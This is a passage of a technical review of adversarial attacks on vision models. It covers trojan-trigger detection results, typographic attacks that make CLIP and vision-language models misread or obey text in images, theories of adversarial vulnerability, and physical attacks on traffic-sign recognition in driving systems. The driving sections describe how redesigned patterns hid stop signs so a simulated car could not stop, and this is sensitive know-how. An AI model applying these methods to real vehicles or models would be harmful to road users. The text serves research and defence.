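| Secret trigger | Label it causes | SNAFUE | Prototype Generation | TextCAVs | FEUD | RFLA-Gen2 |
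|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoon | Lawn mower | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Spoon | Wooden spoon |
| Carrot | Drum | Barrel | Carrot | Carrot | Basket | Carrot |
| Chair | Coho salmon | White dog | Chair | Chair | Chair | Chair |
| Potted plant | Punching bag | Boxing gloves | Christmas tree | Potted plant | Potted plant | Flowerpot |

Some of SNAFUE's wrong guesses may reflect real associations that the network learned in ordinary training, since boxing gloves go with punching bags and a barrel looks like a drum. The benchmark counts them as failures because nobody implanted them. Prototype Generation, a form of feature visualisation with weak priors, also reports that the strong, natural features of a class tend to hide a trojan.

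The two entries that found all four triggers, TextCAVs and RFLA-Gen2, compared the altered network with one that had no trojans. Without generating pictures, TextCAVs translates the names of possible triggers into directions in the network's activations, and ranks them by how much more sensitive the altered network is to each than the clean network is. Success in the competition is encouraging, but finding a flaw that arose by itself is probably much harder. An engineer looking for an unknown flaw in an ordinary network has no flawless copy to compare it with, and the trojans were unusually strong flaws because someone trained the network to have them.

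### Written words

A written word can also act as an adversarial pattern, and it needs no optimisation. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, a model that matches pictures with phrases, and found neurons that respond to one idea in several forms. According to OpenAI, where they did the work, one neuron responds to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs.

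If dollar signs and piggy banks both activate the second neuron, adding dollar signs to another picture should make CLIP more likely to label it a piggy bank. The researchers added them to a picture of a poodle, and CLIP labelled the dog a piggy bank. Handwritten words can also change the label. The Decoder describes an apple that CLIP identified as an iPod because of a paper note with that word on it. Researchers call this a typographic attack. OpenAI points out that it works in the physical world like an adversarial patch, but requires only pen and paper.

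Typographic attacks may help explain how a network could make the same mistake from many viewpoints, a question Lu and colleagues raised about the sticker signs. A network that has learned to read recognises a word at various sizes and angles, just as it recognises an apple. Its response to the word is then stable for the same reason as its correct answers, and its mistake is to treat the word as the name of the object. Other patterns that fool a network from many viewpoints might work in the same way, with the network correctly detecting a feature but misclassifying the object because of it. However, OpenAI's examples do not test this over a range of distances.

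The list of possible labels may also cause part of the error. CLIP chooses the best match from a list of phrases, and if the list contains only "an apple" and "an iPod", neither describes an apple with a note on it. Better-worded phrases reduce the effect considerably. The model can therefore represent more about the picture than its chosen label suggests, so a wrong label alone does not show that it failed to detect the apple.

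Later research has looked for where in the network the confusion arises. According to *QuISE* (2026), Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau linked the attacks in 2022 to an entanglement of written and visual concepts in CLIP's image encoder. More recent studies suggest that the two kinds of concept are at least partly separable. In versions of CLIP built as vision transformers, the image is split into a grid of small squares, and components called attention heads pass information between the squares and into a summary of the whole image. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites work that traces the attacks to particular heads in the later layers, which copy information about written text into the summary used to find the best-matching phrase. The weakness persists in larger versions of the model.

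Typographic attacks still affect recent systems, partly because many vision-language models use CLIP as their image encoder. *Not What You Asked For* reports that these attacks reduced the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average in the SCAM benchmark, which includes photographs of real objects with misleading labels. SCAM dates from 2025, so this average is weak evidence about the newest models, and the models tested may have differed widely. Typographic attacks now also include other kinds. *QuISE* describes some in which a model follows text in an image as an instruction, and others in which a planning program chooses words and positions that suit the scene.

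Adding a word to a picture shows that the word can cause an error. Once researchers know where the text enters the summary, they can also switch off that part of the network to test whether it is responsible. *Dyslexify* (2025) locates the components of CLIP that make it sensitive to text and suppresses them while the model is running, without retraining it. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) also changes a few components that mainly carry information about words, and finds that CLIP then classifies objects much more reliably when the picture contains misleading text. The same change to the image encoders of several leading vision-language models substantially improved their answers to questions about such pictures, which implies that misleading text was still causing errors in those models in mid-2026.

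These results support the hypothesis about written words, since adding the feature causes the error and suppressing the components that carry it reduces the error. Text is relatively easy to test because researchers can print any word and know what it means. The coloured circles that made a network label a bee as a fly would be harder to test this way, because a researcher would first have to establish which property of the circles matters.

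## Explanations of what a perturbation exploits in the network

Copy/paste and typographic tests show some of the features that can fool a network, but not why the network is so sensitive to them, or why a pattern too faint for a person to notice can have the same effect. One explanation is that perturbations imitate fragile clues that help to tell classes apart. Another is that the network is vulnerable because it packs many features into few dimensions. A third is that the network relies on texture and local detail where a person looks at the whole shape. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same perturbation, but they differ in what a pattern would need to keep working when the view changes.

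### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks learn real patterns in the data that people don't notice, and that attackers manipulate those patterns. They treat a feature *f* as any function that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

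$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] \geq \rho, \quad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still agrees, for some γ > 0, after the most damaging perturbation δ in an allowed set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma$$

A non-robust feature passes the first test and fails the second.

In an invented example, each image has 10,000 pixels. In class A, half of the pixels are on average one level brighter than normal and the other half one level darker. In class B, the halves are reversed. Each pixel also varies independently with a standard deviation of 20 levels, so a person cannot see the difference. A network can add up the first half, subtract the second and divide by 10,000. The result averages +1 for class A and −1 for class B, with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the network would almost never be wrong. But an attacker can turn +1 into −1 by shifting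 each pixel two levels toward class B. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage the network from using such a feature.

To test whether real networks use features like this, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled. They picked a wrong class for each training image, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network predict that class, and changed the label to match. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "frog", with only the perturbation connecting the picture to its label. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

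| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, same wrong class for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

These accuracies are above the 10% that guessing would give on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must contain something that also occurs in ordinary pictures of frogs. The last row is the most convincing because a network that learned from the visible animals would get nearly everything wrong. If every dog in the training set is labeled "frog", for example, that network would classify the dogs in the test set as frogs. With random labels, the perturbation may also add a little visible evidence for the new class. Ilyas and colleagues cite a check by Gabriel Goh, who found that this evidence could account for only a small amount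 of accuracy.

The same idea could explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar data would learn similar fragile features. In a test of five architectures, those that learned more from the relabelled images were easier to fool with perturbations made for the original network.

### Perturbations without useful features

Not every adversarial perturbation works this way, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations from which a new network could learn nothing useful. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments on CIFAR-10. Training on the ordinary relabelled sets gave accuracies of 62.0% and 33.4%. For Nakkiran's version, the attack had to fool one network while other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, still gave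 the right label. Training on those images gave 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing. Crawford and colleagues call such perturbations adversarial bugs because they exploit blind spots of a single network.

They also estimated how common bugs are among ordinary attacks. They measured how much each successful perturbation changed the average output of four other networks, compared with the usual difference between clean images of the two classes. At a budget of 1 out of 255, the change was below a tenth of that difference for 64% of perturbations. The share fell to 40% at a budget of 3, 15% at 5 and 0.2% at 8. View-robust patterns usually need large changes to the image, so if these figures carry over, few such patterns would be bugs. However, the measure treats a perturbation that fools similar networks as one that uses real features, and networks of the same design might share a flaw.

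Crawford and colleagues found that perturbations exploiting bugs survived changes of view far less often than those exploiting useful features. They made targeted perturbations with a budget of 16, then randomly flipped, cropped and slightly rotated the images and shifted their colours. Ordinary perturbations kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time, compared with 3.9% for those designed to fool only one network. In the latter group, the network returned to the correct label in 85.7% of cases. This fits Lu and colleagues' hypothesis that fragile and robust perturbations work by different mechanisms, although the ordinary perturbations here were faint too.

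However, the network had trained on these same kinds of change, so it had learned to give the same answer before and after them. The test included no large changes in distance and no changes in perspective. The comparison is also uneven, because an attack that must leave other networks unaffected may push the image less far past the target network's decision boundary.

Ilyas and colleagues call a feature robust if it survives a small change chosen by an attacker, whether or not it survives a move of the camera. In the example with 10,000 pixels, suppose the brighter pixels fill the left half of the image. A camera would still record the difference in brightness from far away. If the brighter and darker pixels instead alternate like a chequerboard, moving the image by one pixel reverses the feature. The two versions are equally useful for classification, and an attacker can reverse either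 with a change of two levels per pixel. On this account, a view-robust perturbation should use the fragile features that persist between views, and there may be many of these or very few.

### A few directions in the image

Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) linked accuracy and vulnerability in a different way in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, a year before the relabelling experiment. They added varying amounts of a fixed pattern to an image and plotted how the score for one class changed. For certain patterns, the score rose or fell steadily, and the curve had almost the same shape whichever image they started with. Each pattern is a direction in the space of images. The networks often retained much of their accuracy when they were given only the parts of each image that lay along a fairly small number of the most influential directions. Standard attacks concentrated on the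 same directions. The patterns looked like low-level structure with no clear connection to their classes.

Jetley and colleagues then tested what happens when perturbed images lose detail, by shrinking them and enlarging them again before classification. They computed the perturbations for AlexNet, an older classifier, with DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The table shows how often the label differed from AlexNet's label for the original image, at the perturbation's original strength and after multiplying it.

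| Shrunk to | Accuracy on clean images | Original strength | Doubled | Ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full size, 227 pixels | 57.75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.80% | 32.75% | 77.25% | 97.65% |
| 150 pixels | 53.50% | 35.55% | 58.35% | 95.65% |
| 100 pixels | 48.10% | 41.65% | 49.25% | 88.30% |

At 200 pixels the perturbations kept 83% of their average size, but two thirds of the attacks failed. DeepFool moves an image barely past the boundary between two labels, so a slight loss of strength is enough to make the attack fail. The weakened perturbations still pushed in the right direction, since a stronger version worked. Even at ten times the original strength, the perturbation's overall size was only about 2% of the image's. This suggests that an attack can fail at a distance because it is too weak, even if the coarse part of its pattern would work if it were stronger.

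The figures at the original strength overstate how well the attack works. Blurring an unaltered picture can also change its label, and the test counts these changes as successes, which is probably why the success rate rises as more detail disappears. The test imitates the loss of detail with distance, but it keeps the object the same size in the frame and doesn't vary the angle or light.

### Interference between features in superposition

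Ilyas and colleagues locate the weakness in the data. Superposition would place it in how the network stores what it has learned. Suppose that a layer has activations *h*, and that it represents each feature *i* as a direction *v<sub>i</sub>* of length 1. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of the feature in a given image, then *h* is the sum of all the *a<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>*. The network can read out feature *j* by measuring how far *h* extends in the direction *v<sub>j</sub>*:

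$$v_j^{\top} h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_j^{\top} v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's true strength. The sum is interference from every other feature whose direction is not at right angles to *v<sub>j</sub>*. Some interference is unavoidable in a layer with more features than dimensions, because their directions cannot all be at right angles. It usually does little harm because a natural image activates only a few features at a time, but an attacker can activate a combination that natural images never contain.

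Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, worked out the best attack on a simple linear network. A matrix *W<sub>e</sub>* compresses the input into the layer, and the score for class *c* is *w<sub>c</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>*h*. For a limited total change, the perturbation that most favours class *k* over class *j* is

$$\delta \propto W_e^{\top}(w_k - w_j)$$

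The difference *w<sub>k</sub>* − *w<sub>j</sub>* is the direction in the layer that raises the score of class *k* relative to that of class *j*. Multiplying it by *W<sub>e</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup> shows how much each input moves the layer's activations in that direction. An input changes the relative score if its direction overlaps with the difference, even if the input has nothing to do with either class.

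The following example uses a two-dimensional arrangement from the same paper, with invented labels and amounts. A network stores evidence for a cat as the direction (1, 0), for a dog as (0, 1) and for a ship as (0.71, −0.71). An input contains 0.4 units of cat, 0.6 of dog and no ship, so the layer holds (0.4, 0.6) and the network outputs "dog". By the formula, an attacker who wants the output "cat" should add cat and ship and remove dog in the proportions 1 to 1.41 to 1, so the largest change is to ship. Adding 0.05 of cat and 0.07 of ship and removing 0.05 of dog moves the layer to (0.5, 0.5). A slightly larger change in the same proportions makes the network output "cat", although the input still contains about 0.55 of dog and only 0.45 of cat.

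In three dimensions, with all the class directions at right angles to each other, the same change would have left the answer at "dog". In two dimensions, the effect also depends on how the directions are arranged. If the ship direction were (0.71, 0.71), ship evidence would raise the cat and dog scores equally, so it would not help the attacker.

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks to decide which of several groups of inputs had the largest total. They compared the perturbations found by a standard iterative attack with those given by the formula. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with about 0 for random directions. This agreement is not very surprising, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, which a gradient attack should follow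 with or without superposition. More direct evidence about superposition comes from networks whose layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, where 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example. These networks had learned to keep the classes at right angles, so any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer.

The transfer experiments used seven classes in two dimensions. When the inputs varied independently, networks trained from different random starting points arranged their features differently, and an attack on one fooled another only 5% of the time. When the classes tended to occur in pairs, the arrangements became more alike and transfer rose to 33%. When each class tended to occur with its neighbours in a ring, the arrangements were nearly identical and transfer reached 98%. Similar training data could therefore give networks the same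 weaknesses even when the overlapping features have no real connection.

The evidence from real image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output, and used the overlaps in that layer to predict each attack's side effects on the other eight classes. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 when the layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. A ResNet-50 showed the same trend, with the correlation falling from 0.80 to 0.33. Its accuracy stayed above 94% throughout, so the pattern doesn't depend on a poor classifier.

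But widening the layer from 2 dimensions to 10 hardly made the vision transformer safer. With a budget of 2 out of 255, its accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%, while its accuracy on clean images rose from about 58% to 89%. Stevinson and colleagues take this as evidence that vulnerability is not merely a result of low capacity. It also means that the attacks did not need interference in the final layer to succeed. They may have exploited interference in earlier layers or a different weakness. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

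In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that the primary cause of adversarial examples may be superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When each feature was present less often, the networks stored more features and became easier to attack. Training the same kind of network on adversarial inputs reduced both its vulnerability and the number of features it stored. However, vulnerability dipped when features settled into opposite pairs, so the relationship was not perfectly regular.

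Nobody can count the features in a large network directly, so for ResNet18 Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of learned features. The autoencoders rebuilt the activations more accurately for versions of ResNet18 trained to withstand stronger attacks, as one would expect if those versions had less superposition. Gorton and Lewis could think of no other explanation, but a network trained to ignore faint detail may have simpler activations, which would be easier to rebuild at any level of superposition. Gorton and Lewis could not reduce superposition in ResNet18 to see whether it became more robust, so the evidence that reducing superposition causes robustness comes from the small networks.

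Neither paper tested whether an attack survives a change of view. Stevinson and colleagues blurred images and added noise and weather effects, but only to measure accuracy without an attack. In the readout formula, the overlaps *v<sub>j</sub>*<sup>⊤</sup>*v<sub>i</sub>* are fixed once training ends, and moving the camera changes only the strengths *a<sub>i</sub>*. This suggests that a view-robust pattern would have to activate interfering features that the network detects from many positions. Such a pattern might contain features that never occur with the target in the training data, whereas a pattern that exploits useful features should contain features that do occur with it.

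### Texture and local evidence

A network may also fail because it bases its answer on small areas of an image. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2019), Robert Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape about 96% of the time, compared with about 22% for a ResNet-50. The same year, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge built a classifier that scores small squares of an image separately and adds up the scores, ignoring where the squares are. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, its five best guesses included the right label for 87.6% of ImageNet pictures. A network can evidently do well on ImageNet with very little information about overall shape.

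Adding up local evidence in this way would help explain why texture suits an attacker who needs a pattern to work from many views. This explanation is an inference, because these experiments used natural or restyled pictures and no adversarial perturbations.

In 2024 Paul Gavrikov and colleagues asked vision-language models about pictures with conflicting shape and texture. The models often favoured shape more than the image encoders inside them did, and the share of shape answers ranged from 49% to 72% depending on how the question was worded. Those models are now old, and all of them fell short of the 96% for people. In 2025 Tom Burgert and colleagues objected that a forced choice between two cues does not measure how much a network depends on either. They removed one cue at a time and concluded that standard convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, such as short edges and contours,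 and that newer designs and training methods reduce this dependence. On that evidence, the weakness is better described as dependence on local features than as dependence on texture, and it may be smaller in current models.

### Networks trained on adversarial images

Perturbations for adversarially trained networks look different from those for ordinary networks. Ilyas and colleagues started with one image and changed it until a network's last hidden layer responded as it did to an unrelated target image. The result still looked like the starting image when the network was ordinary, but resembled the target when the network was adversarially trained. The procedure was otherwise the same, so the difference came from the network. Direct Ascent Synthesis, by contrast, gets recognisable pictures from a standard network because of how it builds the image.

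A simplified model helps to explain this. Ilyas and colleagues consider two classes whose images form clouds of points around the averages μ and −μ, with a spread described by a covariance matrix Σ. The best ordinary classifier weighs the inputs by Σ<sup>−1</sup>μ, so it gives great weight to any direction in which the images vary little. Adversarial training has the same effect as replacing Σ with

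$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix and λ gets smaller as the attacker's budget grows. The added terms make every direction look more variable than it is, and matter most where the true variation is small.

Suppose μ is (1, 0.2), with a variance of 1 in the first direction and 0.0025 in the second. The ordinary weights are (1, 80). The classes differ mainly in the first direction, but an attacker can move an average image across the boundary with a change of 0.21, almost entirely in the second. With λ = 1, the weights become roughly (0.38, 0.19), and the attacker needs a change of 0.98, mostly in the first direction, which makes the image look more like the other class.

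Crawford and colleagues similarly found on CIFAR-10 that manipulating the useful features of an adversarially trained network took a perturbation about four times as large as for an ordinary network. Adversarial training also protected against bugs. Another method, which trains a network to tolerate small changes to its own weights, reduced the share of bugs but left the useful features just as easy to manipulate.

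Adversarial training also tends to shift a network's weakness towards coarser patterns, so a perturbation designed for such a network might lose less of its effect with distance, although it would have to be larger. These experiments were all digital and did not test this.

### People

If a perturbation contains real evidence for the target class, people might respond to it too. Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues tested this in 2018 with perturbations made for a group of networks. They showed each picture for less than a tenth of a second and asked people to choose between two labels. The perturbations shifted people's choices towards the attacker's label. Perturbations turned upside down before being added to the picture had much less effect, so lower image quality alone does not explain the shift.

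In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two versions of a picture, perturbed towards different classes, with no time limit, and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat. Their choices agreed with the networks' slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. The perturbations biased people's judgement, but people still recognised what was in the picture.

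These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that all perturbations exploit blind spots of a single network. They fit better with the idea that some exploit useful features that people and networks partly share. The perturbations had to fool several networks at once, which would have screened out most blind spots specific to one network. Both studies showed people flat pictures on a screen and did not vary the view. A pattern that fools a network from every side might influence people more strongly, but that is a guess.

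### An experiment with real changes of view

Only the tests by Crawford and colleagues and by Jetley and colleagues altered the picture after the attack, and both did so in software. A better test would make several perturbations for each of many objects, one optimised for a single view and the others optimised with EOT for increasingly wide ranges of distance, angle and light. All would have the same size limit, because larger perturbations make more use of useful features regardless of the range of views. Researchers would then print a sample of the perturbations and photograph them from positions that the optimisation had not included.

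Researchers could test whether view-robust perturbations contain useful features by repeating the relabelling experiment with them. They would train a new network on the altered objects, using the attacker's labels, and then test it on ordinary photographs. The labels would be assigned so that a network relying on the objects' visible features would misclassify those photographs. If the network still did better than chance, the perturbations would contain features that also occur in real examples of the target. Each object would need its own perturbation, since otherwise the network could memorise one pattern for each label. The perturbations would also have to be faint, or people would have to check that they did not visibly depict the target.

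Testing for interference would require several classifiers with similar accuracy but final layers of different widths. Researchers could use the overlaps in the final layer to predict an attack's side effects on other classes, then measure those effects separately at each camera position. If interference explains view-robustness, the predictions should hold across positions, and patterns should work over a wider range when the layer is narrower. To test for local evidence, researchers could cut each pattern into tiles and shuffle them. A pattern that kept most of its effect could not depend much on overall shape, but one that lost it might only have suffered from the new edges between tiles. Shuffling an ordinary photograph of the target in the same way would help to distinguish the effect of those edges from the loss of overall shape.

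## From fooled images to failures of whole systems

A detector's mistake does harm only if the rest of the system acts on it. In July 2017, Lu and colleagues argued that adversarial perturbations pose little threat to self-driving cars, because a perturbation works only from a narrow range of distances and angles, while a moving car sees a sign from many. They reasoned that a majority vote over recent frames should usually recover the right answer.

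Their own perturbations did work only over a narrow range, but within a year Chen and colleagues had built signs that detectors failed to identify correctly for nearly the whole of a car's approach. The rest of the argument depends on how a car combines its camera frames.

### A vote over frames

Suppose that a pattern fools the detector in a share *p* of frames, independently in each, and that the car goes by the majority of the latest 11. The vote is wrong if the pattern fools at least six of them, which has the probability

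$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,p^k(1-p)^{11-k}$$

The vote is wrong about 8% of the time if *p* is 30%, and about 92% of the time if *p* is 70%. Voting amplifies whichever outcome is more likely, so a weak attack succeeds less often and a strong one more often.

Neighbouring frames are nearly the same picture, so their errors are not independent. If 11 frames were equivalent to only three independent ones, the two figures would be 22% and 78%. If all 11 always agreed, the vote would change nothing. Lu and colleagues noticed that across several pictures taken in the same setting, the detector's ordinary errors were quite random but adversarial effects were quite consistent. This counts against their proposal, because voting removes random errors much better than consistent ones.

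A vote also takes time to change. Lu and colleagues made signs in December 2017 that worked better from far away than close up, although they had expected the vote to start with many correct frames. After 11 wrong frames, the car needs six right ones to change the result. At two frames a second, the rate in their road test, this takes three seconds, and a car at 30 km/h travels 25 m in that time. At 20 frames a second, the car travels only 2.5 m, but the frames are more alike and their errors are more correlated.

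### Tracking and the distance needed to stop

Driving systems generally track each object from frame to frame instead of taking a simple vote. *Weighted Average Precision* (Li and Velipasalar, 2020) describes the most common method, the Kalman filter. It predicts where an object will be in the next frame, then averages that prediction with the detected position, giving more weight to the more certain of the two. The open-source driving systems Apollo and Autoware both use it. The tracker drops an object only after the detector has missed it for a set number of frames in a row.

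In one typical configuration, the tracker starts following an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. If the detector has an independent 90% chance of finding a sign in each frame, any four frames have a 66% chance of starting a track, while six frames have a one-in-a-million chance of ending it. If the chance per frame is only 30%, four frames start a track less than 1% of the time. An attacker therefore does much better by hiding the sign from the start than by making it disappear later.

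Li and Velipasalar concluded that tracking makes attacks harder but that strong ones still succeed. As a defence, they proposed running the detector on each frame and on a copy with fewer colour levels, and raising an alarm if the two results disagree for longer than the tracker would tolerate. The defence assumes that small changes to the picture disrupt an adversarial pattern, but patterns made with EOT are optimised to withstand such changes. They tested it only on digital attacks inserted into videos.

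In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) measured how altered stop signs affect a whole driving system. They printed full-size signs carrying published attacks and filmed each one at the roadside from 4 to 45 m away. They recorded how often four detectors found each sign in each of nine distance ranges. Then they ran a tracker, a planner, and speed and steering controllers in a driving simulator, deleting stop-sign detections at random to match the measured rates.

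Averaged over the distance ranges, the five combinations of attack and detector had a success rate of about 45%. Yet the simulated car never drove past the stop line at 25, 30 or 35 mph, in ten runs at each speed. The tracker had always picked up the sign before the car reached the last point at which it could stop. With speed *v* and deceleration *a*, the distance needed to stop is

$$d_{min} = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

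At 35 mph (15.6 m/s), a car braking hard at 6 m/s² needs about 20 m to stop. If the system first detects the sign within that distance, it is too late to prevent a violation. Farther away, a few frames in which it detects the sign may be enough to start tracking it.

The average success rate also makes the attacks look stronger than they were. The stickers that Eykholt and colleagues designed for YOLO v2 had an average success rate of 71%, but at long distances this detector missed unaltered signs too. It missed the clean sign an average of 66% of the time, calculated the same way, so the stickers added only about 5 percentage points. The table shows how often YOLO v2 found the sign, including under a redesigned version of the attack.

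| Distance | Clean sign | Published attack | Redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58% | 64% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90% | 34% |
| 10–15 m | 71% | 76% | 12% |
| 15–20 m | 31% | 35% | 0% |
| Over 20 m | 0% | almost 0% | 0% |

At 25 mph, a car braking hard needs about 10 m to stop. Between 10 and 20 m, the detector found the sign altered by the published attack slightly more often than the clean one. The redesigned attack nearly hid the sign at those distances, and the simulated car failed to stop in all ten runs. The detector still found the sign in most frames at 4 to 5 m, but by then the car could no longer stop in time.

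Wang and colleagues made two changes to EOT to achieve this. First, they sampled each size of sign in proportion to how often a moving car would record it. Earlier attacks had sampled all sizes equally often, which gave too much weight to close views. A sign's width in pixels, *s*, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car at constant speed records frames of each size in proportion to 1/*s*². A sign twice as wide therefore appears in a quarter as many frames. Second, they optimised only for distances between the last possible braking point and the furthest point at which the detector can find a clean sign.

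With both changes, the violation rate averaged about 70% over six combinations of attack and speed. Changing only the sampling of sizes gave 20%, and changing only the range gave 28%. An attacker can therefore cause a violation with a pattern that works from a limited range, if the car has to decide within that range. This undermines the 2017 argument's inference that a pattern that works from a narrow range of views poses only a small threat.

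Whether an attack causes a traffic violation also depends on the car's speed and braking. In tests at 35 mph with three tracker settings, a published attack on YOLOv5 caused violations only when the car braked gently, at 3.4 m/s². Gentle braking lengthens the stopping distance to about 36 m, so the attack only has to work from far away, where hiding a sign is easier.

The study's finding that earlier attacks had no effect on the whole system applies only to stop signs. In the same simulator, the car hit a pedestrian wearing a published T-shirt pattern in 47% of runs on average, and one wearing a redesigned version in 82%. There are no figures for a pedestrian in an ordinary shirt, so some of these collisions may be due to the detector's normal errors.

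The simulation may also have made the car look safer than it was, because it deleted detections independently. Six misses in a row are then very unlikely unless the miss rate is high, whereas real misses tend to cluster. However, the attacker had full access to the detector, which someone attacking a commercial car would rarely have.

### Signs that a car remembers

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four recent cars from major brands. They reproduced three published attacks that hide signs and optimised each on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, giving 30 combinations of attack and target. On the roof of a car park, they drove past each sign three times at 5 mph.

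The cars displayed every clean sign correctly. Only two of the 30 combinations hid a sign, both with the stop sign and the same car, and both worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was therefore 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between research models.

Three runs give only a rough estimate of an attack's success rate. At 95% confidence, three successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 37%, and three failures with one as high as 63%. Together, the 28 failures are strong evidence that these attacks do not transfer reliably, but they do not show that any particular car is safe from a particular pattern.

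The researchers suspected that the cars' memory was partly responsible. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still registered the sign. Tracking typically lasts less than three seconds, but these three kept the sign in memory until they had passed it.

With this kind of memory, a single successful detection can defeat an attempt to hide a sign, and a single false one can make a fake sign appear. Suppose that the approach gives the car *m* separate chances to store a sign, and that an attack succeeds on chance *j* with probability *f<sub>j</sub>*. The success rates for the whole approach are then

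$$P_{hide} = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j \qquad\qquad P_{fake} = 1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-f_j)$$

The table compares these with the vote of 11 frames, assuming five chances to store a sign, equal success rates throughout and independent outcomes.

| Success per frame or chance | Vote of 11 is wrong | Hidden from memory | Fake sign stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8% | 0.2% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 70% | 92% | 17% | 99.8% |
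| 90% | almost 100% | 59% | almost 100% |

An attack that fools the detector 70% of the time would nearly always win the vote, but it would seldom hide a sign from a car that remembers signs it has already detected. Correlated errors would reduce these differences.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to their own outdoor measurements of attacks on research detectors. The estimated success rate of the hiding attack by Eykholt and colleagues fell from 57% per frame to 7% per approach. The rate for the hiding attack that Zhao and colleagues published in 2019 fell from 87% to 45%. The fake sign by Zhao and colleagues fooled the detector in only about a third as many frames as their hiding attack, but its estimated success rate per approach was 88%. Memory also removes most of the benefit of some design improvements. Nesting a close-range pattern inside a long-range one raised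 a fake sign's success rate by 22 percentage points per frame, but only from 98% to 100% per approach.

But memory does not explain all the failures in the commercial cars. All six attacks failed on the one car that showed no lasting memory of signs, and the only car that any attack fooled had such a memory. Poor transfer from public detectors to the cars' own networks may matter more. The slow speed also made signs harder to hide, because a car at 5 mph has six times as long to store a sign as it does at 30 mph. An attack that blocks 90% of a car's chances to store a sign would hide it throughout 59% of approaches with five chances, but only 4% of approaches with 30.

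An attack that makes a car mistake one sign for another has to fool whichever reading the car keeps. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack must work at the farthest distance from which the car reads the sign. If later readings override earlier ones, an attack on a speed limit sign must work at the nearest distance, because the new limit applies only once the car has passed the sign. A pattern that works at only one distance could therefore fool one car every time and never fool another.

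Fake signs have worked well in later tests. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), researchers drove cars from two leading brands past fake signs ten times in each scenario, clearing the cars' memory between runs. The cars displayed a 5 km/h limit or a warning about children crossing in 97% of runs. This fits the prediction that faking a sign is easier than hiding one, although the tests took place on one sunny afternoon. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had earlier reported the first successful attack on a production car's sign recognition.

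In the tests of commercial cars, an attack counted as successful if the car displayed the wrong information or none. Some cars only inform the driver, who can still see the road, while others may adjust their speed automatically. A display error is therefore closer to harm than a wrong label from a research model, but it does not necessarily lead to a crash.

### Maps and other sensors

A map that records stop signs can compensate when a car's camera misses one. Maps did not affect the commercial tests, because the signs were placed on a roof temporarily. Wang and colleagues also found no evidence that 12 of the 13 leading brands with sign recognition combined camera data with other sources. Maps would help least with temporary signs, such as those at roadworks.

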